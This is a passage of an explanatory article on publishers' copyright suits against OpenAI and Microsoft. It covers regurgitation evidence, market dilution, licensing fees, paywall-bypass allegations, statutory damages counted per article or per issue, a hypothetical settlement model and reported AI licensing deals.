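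Logs from after OpenAI introduced its filter against regurgitation show how much copied text reached users, not how much the model had memorized. They are a fair measure of market harm for that period, since text that the filter blocked couldn't replace an article. The publishers wanted the 88 million older logs that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce because the later logs don't show what happened before the filter.

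The older logs may already be in the evidence. According to PPC Land, experts for the two sides identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations in their opening reports. That total matches the 20 million sample plus the 88 million older logs, though PPC Land doesn't say where it came from. If the 24 cases are among the 68, the older logs contain 44, or 0.5 per million. A lower rate before the filter would be surprising and would help OpenAI. But the experts may have searched the two sets differently, so the rates may not be comparable.

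OpenAI's expert concluded that users could easily have identified the source of the text in 63 of the 68 cases. OpenAI cites this finding in response to the claim that it concealed infringement by removing bylines and copyright notices. The finding could support either side's argument about market harm. A user who had pasted in part of an article may already have had access to it, but one who asked for a Times article by name and received the text had less reason to visit the Times.

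### Dilution and the study the authors dropped

As evidence of dilution, the publishers cite "pink slime", their term for poor-quality articles that copy or remix real reporting and pose as local journalism. They calculate that generating a million 500-word articles with OpenAI's models would cost about $6,800, or less than one cent each. PPC Land reports that the Times spends close to $2 billion a year on about half a million works, or roughly $4,000 each. The publishers also describe Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees.

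This shows that people can produce an enormous number of fake news articles cheaply, but not how many readers or advertisers those articles take from the Times. Someone who wants the Times's war reporting may have no interest in an invented local newspaper. The Daily News papers might have a stronger argument, because they publish the kind of local news that these sites imitate.

The publishers would also have to connect the harm to the copying of their articles. If a model trained without those articles could write pink slime just as well, requiring a license for them would do little to prevent the harm. This is awkward for publishers who argue that the models didn't need news articles to learn language.

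According to Rijo, several outside briefs argue against the dilution theory. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026), who supports neither side, calls dilution a speculative collective harm that fits poorly with individual rights. A copyright owner sues over particular works, but a flood of AI articles affects everyone who writes for the same readers, including people whose work the company never copied. Sag accepts that indirect substitution for an author's expression might count as harm in some circumstances.

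The book authors had what looked like better evidence in "Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books," a paper by their expert Tuhin Chakrabarty. OpenAI and Microsoft told the court that the book authors' lawyers had funded the paper without disclosing it. The book authors and the people who wrote the paper denied the accusation in sworn declarations, but on October 2, 2026, the book authors gave notice that they would no longer rely on the paper. Four days later, Stein barred them from using it and struck a related report by another expert, Michael Lasinski, as reported in PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026).

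Stein granted the request because nobody opposed it, and did not decide who had paid for the paper. His order applies only to the book authors' cases, so the news publishers lost no evidence. It leaves him with less research on dilution in the related case. The accusation may also make him look more carefully at who paid for other studies, though he already has reason to because both sides' economists work for a party.

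### Whether lost license fees count

American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, the photocopying case that the book authors cite, is also the news publishers' best precedent on license fees. The journal publishers couldn't show that they had lost many subscriptions, but companies could buy permission to photocopy through the Copyright Clearance Center, which collected fees for publishers. The Second Circuit counted the lost fees as harm and ruled against Texaco.

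The court recognized that this reasoning could be circular. A publisher can almost always say it lost the fee the defendant should have paid, but the defendant owed that fee only if the copying wasn't fair use. The judges therefore counted only lost fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". Judge Dennis Jacobs, who later wrote the separate opinion in NXIVM, dissented. He thought the limit didn't solve the problem, because a market for permission to photocopy would develop only if courts first decided that people needed permission.

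The news publishers can point to a licensing market, since AI companies other than OpenAI have bought licenses, including one that licensed articles from the Times. OpenAI can reply that this market barely existed when it trained GPT-3 in 2020, three years before it made a deal with the Associated Press. Whether a market was "likely to be developed" by then is partly a factual question.

OpenAI can also cite a Second Circuit precedent, Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley (2006). A publisher had tried to license images of concert posters for a history of the Grateful Dead, failed to agree on terms and used them anyway. The court found fair use and said that a copyright owner can't claim a market for transformative uses merely by offering licenses for them. OpenAI's situation is similar because it also negotiated before the Times sued.

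The license argument therefore depends heavily on the first factor. If Stein finds training highly transformative, he should probably give lost training fees little or no weight under Bill Graham. But lost retrieval fees should probably count under Texaco if he finds that ChatGPT's answers serve the same purpose as news articles.

David Buttle, the founder of the publisher licensing coalition Spur, told Digiday that the defendants' "own conduct establishes that the content has a market price", as Abu-Fadel reports. He was referring to evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI had priced content and exchanged it with each other.

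That evidence would make it harder for the companies to argue that the articles had no commercial value. It could also show that pricing them was practical. But a price agreed between OpenAI and Microsoft isn't necessarily the price of a copyright license. Microsoft may have charged for collecting and organizing web pages, just as a photocopying shop charges for copies without owning the rights to the book. The publishers would need to show that the price depended on the articles themselves.

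Sag similarly objects that AI companies may have signed their existing deals with publishers to get access to an archive or avoid a lawsuit, even if they believe they need no permission to train. He also argues that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. This argument is more convincing for millions of blogs than for a few large news companies, which can negotiate through one office.

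### How a paywall bypass would add to the harm

The Times sells subscriptions to its paywalled articles. If ChatGPT gave people those articles, or summaries that followed them closely, it would compete directly with those subscriptions. This is more serious than answering a question from a free page, where the publisher loses a visit and perhaps some advertising revenue.

Such a loss could be significant without showing up in the evidence OpenAI relies on. Suppose 12,000 of the Times's 12 million subscribers, or 0.1 percent, each paying $25 a month, canceled because ChatGPT gave them what they wanted. The Times would lose $3.6 million a year, but its total subscribers could still increase.

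The publishers would still have to prove a connection between the bypass and what users received. If an OpenAI employee got past the paywall to collect training text and the model never repeated it, the bypass gave readers no way to avoid a subscription. If Browse used the same method to answer questions about current news, the harm would be much easier to see. The message to Greg Brockman about a "hack" doesn't establish that either happened.

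A bypass could also harm the Times's ability to sell bulk access to its archive. Here the publishers can partly avoid the circularity problem, because a newspaper can charge an AI company for opening a locked archive whether or not the later copying is fair use. The fourth factor allows Stein to consider what would happen if the conduct became widespread. If every AI company could bypass paywalls for free, the Times would have little access left to sell.

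Sag offers some support for this approach. He argues that OpenAI's use of "unsavory sources" should be considered under the fourth factor, not as a separate use, and that lawful access may be relevant to market harm in some cases. The paywall evidence could then matter even if Stein gave almost no weight to bad faith under the first factor.

OpenAI could still argue that a lost access fee isn't the same as a sale lost because expression was copied. It could also say that it would have found many of the articles elsewhere for free, for example in Common Crawl's archive. The harm would therefore depend on how many subscriber-only articles it took.

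## How the evidence could change licensing talks

A company facing a copyright claim compares the price of a deal with what it expects to lose in court, and the publisher compares that price with what it expects to win. Evidence that makes a publisher more likely to win can raise what an AI company will pay, even before a judge rules. The unsealed messages probably raise that amount only slightly, and the way courts count newspaper articles when they set damages matters far more.

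### Damages for each work

Statutory damages for infringement range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The New York Times says in its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) that OpenAI and Microsoft owe it "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages". Minimum statutory damages would be $8.1 billion for the 10.8 million works that all the News Plaintiffs assert, or $4.7 billion for the 6.3 million that their experts say OpenAI used in training.

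The real figure could be far lower, partly because a publisher can collect statutory damages only for works it registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. For works it registered later, it can still claim its actual losses and the infringer's profits, but it has to prove them. OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the articles, according to PayAuthors.

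Copyright registration is easier for print newspapers, which can register a month of daily issues with one application. Fortune (2024) made a similar point about the Times when three online outlets sued OpenAI. News websites had no practical way to register in bulk until the Copyright Office created one in July 2024, after OpenAI had released GPT-4.

The three-year limit on copyright claims could exclude from the case articles that OpenAI copied only for its early models, although Judge Stein has so far refused to dismiss the older claims. The limit would matter less for articles that OpenAI copied again for later models. A publisher gets one award per work no matter how often a defendant copied it, so one recent infringement could be enough to receive that award.

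The largest uncertainty is what counts as a work. The Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and a daily newspaper is a compilation of articles. The Second Circuit looks at how the owner issued the material. In 2010 it allowed only one award per album for songs released as albums, and in 2016 it allowed separate awards for songs also sold individually.

The publishers have asked Stein to rule that damages should be counted per article rather than per issue, PPC Land reports, and OpenAI opposes this. The publishers can argue that they post each article separately on their websites. OpenAI can answer that two-thirds of the Times's works date from before 1981, when readers could buy only the whole paper.

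The difference is enormous. The Times's articles in the suit span 97 years, or about 35,400 daily issues if the paper appeared every day.

| How the court counts the Times's works | Number of works | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every article | 6,030,928 | $4.5 billion | $181 billion | $905 billion |
| By issue before 1981, by article after that | About 2.03 million | $1.5 billion | $61 billion | $304 billion |
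| Every daily issue | About 35,400 | $27 million | $1.1 billion | $5.3 billion |

These totals assume that OpenAI infringed every work and that the Times registered them all in time. They also show why large claims in news reports should be read with care. The Decoder's *Copyright pressure mounts as OpenAI battles over newspapers and pirate libraries* reports that nine regional newspapers are seeking damages that could exceed $10 billion. About 67,000 articles would reach that sum at $150,000 each, but the same articles would bring about $50 million at $750 each.

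### How a knowing bypass could raise the award

Infringement is willful if the defendant knew that it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. Willfulness raises the maximum award but leaves the minimum at $750.

Getting around a paywall suggests that someone expected the newspaper to object, but OpenAI would answer that it honestly believed training was fair use. The California rulings of June 2025 make that belief look reasonable, though they came years after much of the copying.

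A bypass could also increase the award without a finding of willfulness. When courts in the Second Circuit choose a sum within the ordinary range, they consider the infringer's state of mind, the money it saved by infringing and the owner's lost revenue. They also consider how well the infringer cooperated in providing evidence, so the dispute over OpenAI's search tools could affect damages too.

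But the increase would apply only to articles connected with the bypass. If OpenAI had taken 20,000 articles with a forged login, a finding of willfulness would raise the maximum damages for those articles from $600 million to $3 billion. The finding would not automatically raise the maximum for millions of articles from Common Crawl.

The Daily News papers' *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges more broadly that the defendants knew, or should have known, that training involved unauthorized copying on a massive scale. If a jury accepted that, it could find willful infringement for far more articles than it could based on the paywall message.

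### A worked example

Suppose, using assumed figures, that a regional newspaper group with 100,000 articles eligible for statutory damages has not yet sued OpenAI. Both sides expect a court to award $1,000 per article, or $100 million in total, if the group wins. The case would take three years and cost each side $10 million in legal fees. Both sides discount future money by 10 percent a year, so $100 million in three years is worth about $75.1 million today.

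The $10 million figure is plausible for a large case. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, reports that the Times booked $4 million in AI litigation costs, apparently for a single quarter. At that rate, three years of litigation would cost $48 million.

If both sides give the group a 40 percent chance of winning, OpenAI's expected loss is 40 percent of $75.1 million, or $30.1 million. It would also save $10 million in fees by settling, so it should be willing to pay up to $40.1 million. The group expects to win the same $30.1 million but would spend $10 million to get it, so it should accept anything above $20.1 million. In general:

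- OpenAI's highest price = p × D ÷ (1 + r)^t + C
- The publisher's lowest price = p × D ÷ (1 + r)^t − K

Here p is the publisher's chance of winning, D is the damages, r is the yearly discount rate, t is the number of years, and C and K are the two sides' legal costs. The sides could settle anywhere between the two prices, and the midpoint is a reasonable guess if neither side negotiates better.

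If the unsealed messages raise the group's chance of winning to 45 percent, the midpoint rises 12.5 percent, from $30.1 million to $33.8 million. Each row after the second changes one assumption and keeps the 45 percent chance unless it lists a different chance.

| Assumption | Publisher's lowest price | OpenAI's highest price | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the unsealing, 40 percent chance | $20.1 million | $40.1 million | $30.1 million |
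| After the unsealing, 45 percent chance | $23.8 million | $43.8 million | $33.8 million |
| 60 percent chance | $35.1 million | $55.1 million | $45.1 million |
| $750 per article | $15.4 million | $35.4 million | $25.4 million |
| $3,000 per article, about what Anthropic paid per book | $91.4 million | $111.4 million | $101.4 million |
| Court counts 2,000 issues, not 100,000 articles | Below zero | $10.7 million | $0.7 million |
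| Publisher's legal costs are $20 million | $13.8 million | $43.8 million | $28.8 million |
| Case takes one year | $30.9 million | $50.9 million | $40.9 million |
| Case takes five years | $17.9 million | $37.9 million | $27.9 million |

In this example, cutting the case from three years to one adds more to the price than the messages do. Counting by issue removes almost all of the group's bargaining power, because the group would spend more on the suit than it could expect to win. OpenAI might still pay something to avoid legal fees, but it would have little reason to believe a threat to sue.

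The five-point increase may be too high for a publisher other than the Times, because the message to Greg Brockman was only about the Times's paywall. Nick Turley's remark about substitution applies to publishers in general, so it is more useful in other publishers' talks.

The calculation also assumes that both sides give the group the same chance of winning. If the group put its chance at 60 percent and OpenAI put it at 20 percent, the group would want at least $35.1 million and OpenAI would pay at most $25.0 million, so they would not settle. Dramatic messages can widen this gap, because a publisher may overestimate how much they help its case while OpenAI, which knows the context, may not.

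Expected damages also leave out the risk of a court order. The Seattle Times and Newsday have asked for datasets and models to be impounded or destroyed, according to SentiSense's *Seattle Times and Newsday sue OpenAI and Microsoft*. Even a small chance of losing a model could persuade a company to pay more than its expected damages. But a company with hundreds of possible claimants also has a reason to hold out, since a generous deal with one publisher will lead others to ask for the same.

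### Who learned something from the unsealing

The unsealing probably changed little between OpenAI and the Times, because lawyers on both sides already had the messages. Any effect on their estimates of the case probably came earlier. But the protective order may have kept Times executives, who would approve a settlement, from reading the messages until they were unsealed in September.

Other publishers deciding whether to sue can now quote Turley and ask for similar messages in discovery. Other AI companies can see how their own employees' chats might look if a newspaper published them. This could make these companies more willing to settle before discovery starts, even if the messages do not change the law of fair use.

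According to Abu-Fadel, the stronger position in licensing talks that Davies and Guaglione predicted depended on the Times winning, especially on substitution or circumvention of the paywall. A small effect on the talks wouldn't require a win, but it is reasonable to think a large one would. Until Stein rules, both sides are still negotiating prices based on the risk of an unfavorable ruling.

### What AI companies pay for news

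Companies rarely disclose what they pay for licenses, and reported figures often combine payments for very different rights. A license may include training, the use of current articles in answers, access to an archive, or a promise not to sue.

The Times signed its first AI license, a deal with Amazon, in May 2025. It lets Amazon train models on Times material and show summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Amazon would pay $20 million to $25 million a year. In 2024, the Journal had reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

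*Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) cites the Journal's report of another News Corp deal, this one with Meta. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) gives estimates for OpenAI's agreements with two Indian newspaper groups. A newsletter headline in *Pay Us for Our Content* (White, 2026) lists a reported deal between Google and the European publisher Mediahuis.

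| Publisher | AI company | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for three years |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Mediahuis | Google | €40 million, period unclear |
| Bennett, Coleman and Co, publisher of the Times of India | OpenAI | About $5 million a year |
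| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | About $3 million a year |

The Times produces about half a million works a year, so Amazon's fee comes to $40 to $50 per new work. That is a small fraction of the roughly $4,000 the Times spends on each work, and of the $750 minimum award for infringement. The comparison is rough, because the license probably covers older material too and Amazon doesn't receive exclusive rights. Still, it suggests that companies currently pay far less for news than a court could award per article. A publisher with a strong legal claim would have good reason to ask for more.

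Some licensing income doesn't come from a clearly priced AI deal. Davies reports that People Inc., a magazine publisher, calls its agreement with Meta an "all-you-can-eat" deal at a flat price. People Inc. said Meta and Apple News contributed significantly to its $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but that total includes other business.

### Collective licenses and crawling fees

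Publishers can also work together on licensing, as they do in David Buttle's coalition, Spur. Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, describes a collective license that pays according to use. A publisher might receive less if an AI product used its article only to check a fact. Payment also depends on whether the answer credits the publisher.

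This arrangement requires good records of what the AI product used. It also fits retrieval better than training, because a company can log each article it fetches for an answer but can't easily measure how much an article contributed to a model.

AI companies have set up their own systems for paying publishers. The AI search company Perplexity created a $42.5 million pool for publishers in October 2025, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Perplexity said it would divide the money according to how often users of its Comet browser visited publishers' articles, how often the articles appeared in its search results and how often its AI agent used them. The Associated Press, USA Today Co. and People Inc. agreed to be launch partners in a Microsoft marketplace for publishers' content.

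Cloudflare began testing a more direct method, called pay per crawl, in July 2025. A publisher sets a price for each page. When an AI company's crawler requests a page, Cloudflare can reply with the price instead. The crawler can then repeat the request with the company's agreement to pay. At an assumed price of one cent per page, a million pages would bring the publisher $10,000.

Such a fee works only if the publisher can recognize the crawler and withhold the article. If the crawler can pass for an ordinary reader, or get the same text from Common Crawl, its owner has less reason to pay. A secure paywall therefore does more to support these fees than an old message about a workaround. A ruling that penalized bypassing paywalls would also help, because it would make taking articles without paying riskier.

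### Deals and suits since the unsealing

Several deals have followed the unsealing, but none of the reports about them mentions the unsealed messages as a reason.

Anthropic's agreement with the Associated Press doesn't clearly show that OpenAI's documents changed licensing talks. In August 2026, media executives said that Anthropic believed fair use covered its use of publishers' articles and had no plans for licenses. It signed with the AP just before the November elections, in what Ehsan calls its first paid license with a digital news publisher. But the agreement covered polling data for Election Night, which Anthropic needed quickly and reliably, and isn't known to include the AP's archive. Canadian publishers had also sued Anthropic by November 2, according to Tobitt, so any legal pressure didn't necessarily come from OpenAI's documents.

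Condé Nast's deal with Meta has a commercial explanation too. Meta has been expanding its AI assistant, Muse, which helps people shop, and Buttle told Davies that product and lifestyle journalism could support the shopping features. According to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*, Apple has offered partnerships to more than 20 news organizations so that Siri can use their journalism, but it didn't disclose the price. Without prices from before and after September 17, nobody outside these companies can tell whether publishers are getting better terms.

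The clearest link may be a lawsuit that USA Today Co. and 13 affiliated newspaper companies filed against OpenAI on October 8. PayAuthors' *USA Today and 13 other Gannett newspaper companies sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that their complaint cites a Microsoft executive's internal description of OpenAI's conduct. This may be one of the remarks unsealed three weeks earlier, though PayAuthors doesn't identify it. Even if it is, it may not have prompted the suit. The complaint also includes other evidence, such as the 83,266 entries from usatoday.com in OpenAI's WebText dataset.

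USA Today Co. was already licensing articles to Meta when it sued OpenAI. *USA Today network, including Courier Journal, sue OpenAI* (Goodman and Sonka, 2026) reports that 19 publications are involved. The Times has likewise sued three AI companies while licensing to Amazon. A publisher can use the price from one deal to argue for what another company should pay.

Publishers were suing at a steady pace before the unsealing. The Seattle Times and Newsday sued on September 4, and SentiSense reports that they already alleged scraping that bypassed paywalls. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft* that their suits, with those of Wikihow and Argentina's Editorial Perfil, brought the number of publisher cases past a dozen. A few more suits in October and November are therefore weak evidence that the documents "fueled" litigation.

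The Times and several regional newspapers have also sued Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that they accuse it of collecting news and selling it to AI developers. If such suits succeed, AI companies may find it harder to avoid publishers' fees by buying news from someone else.

Lawsuits can end in licenses. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company, Tobitt reports. The price isn't public, so the settlement doesn't show how much the lawsuit was worth.

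### Smaller publishers and weaker paywalls

A small publisher may have a good claim and still be unable to use it. If a local newspaper had 5,000 eligible articles and the other assumptions stayed the same, its expected award would be worth about $1.7 million today, much less than the $10 million cost of the case, so OpenAI could reasonably ignore its threat to sue.

If 30 such newspapers sued together and shared the same $10 million bill, they could expect a combined gain of $40.7 million after costs, or about $1.4 million each. More than 30 newspaper owners have sued together. Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026) says that they own nearly 400 local and regional publications and accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of taking hundreds of thousands of articles. Lawyers who work for a share of the award can also reduce the upfront cost, but they will want a case large enough to justify the risk.

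Paywall evidence is little help to publishers whose articles are free to read. Ziff Davis earns most of its money from advertising, licensing, syndication and commissions on products, according to Judge Stein's December 2025 *Opinion and Order*. The company can use Turley's remark to argue that ChatGPT takes its readers, but it can't claim that OpenAI avoided paying for a subscription. A publisher whose server sends the full text to everyone has a similar problem, even if a script hides it on the screen.

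### If OpenAI wins on fair use

A ruling for OpenAI could lower licensing prices across the industry. Axios expects such a ruling to greatly weaken publishers' ability to control AI companies' use of their work and earn money from it. In the worked example, reducing the newspaper group's chance of winning to 10 percent would cut the midpoint from $33.8 million to $7.5 million. Avoiding legal fees would then account for most of what OpenAI was still willing to pay.

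The fall in licensing fees would depend on what Stein decided. If he ruled that only training was fair use, AI companies would have less reason to pay for old articles they had already copied, but they might still need licenses to fetch current ones. Publishers with large archives and little breaking news would lose the most.

Even if Stein found both training and retrieval fair, AI companies would still need access to current articles, and fair use doesn't require a newspaper to open its paywall. Companies would keep paying for a fast, dependable feed from publishers that could withhold one, as Anthropic paid the AP for polling data. The price would depend on how many other outlets had the same news. A publisher could charge for early access to an exclusive investigation but would get little for rewritten wire stories.

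Legislators could also change the market. Abu-Fadel notes a push in Europe, Brazil and elsewhere for statutory licensing, in which the law requires payment and may set the amount. Publishers covered by such a law would depend less on proving infringement, so OpenAI's old messages would have less effect on their earnings.
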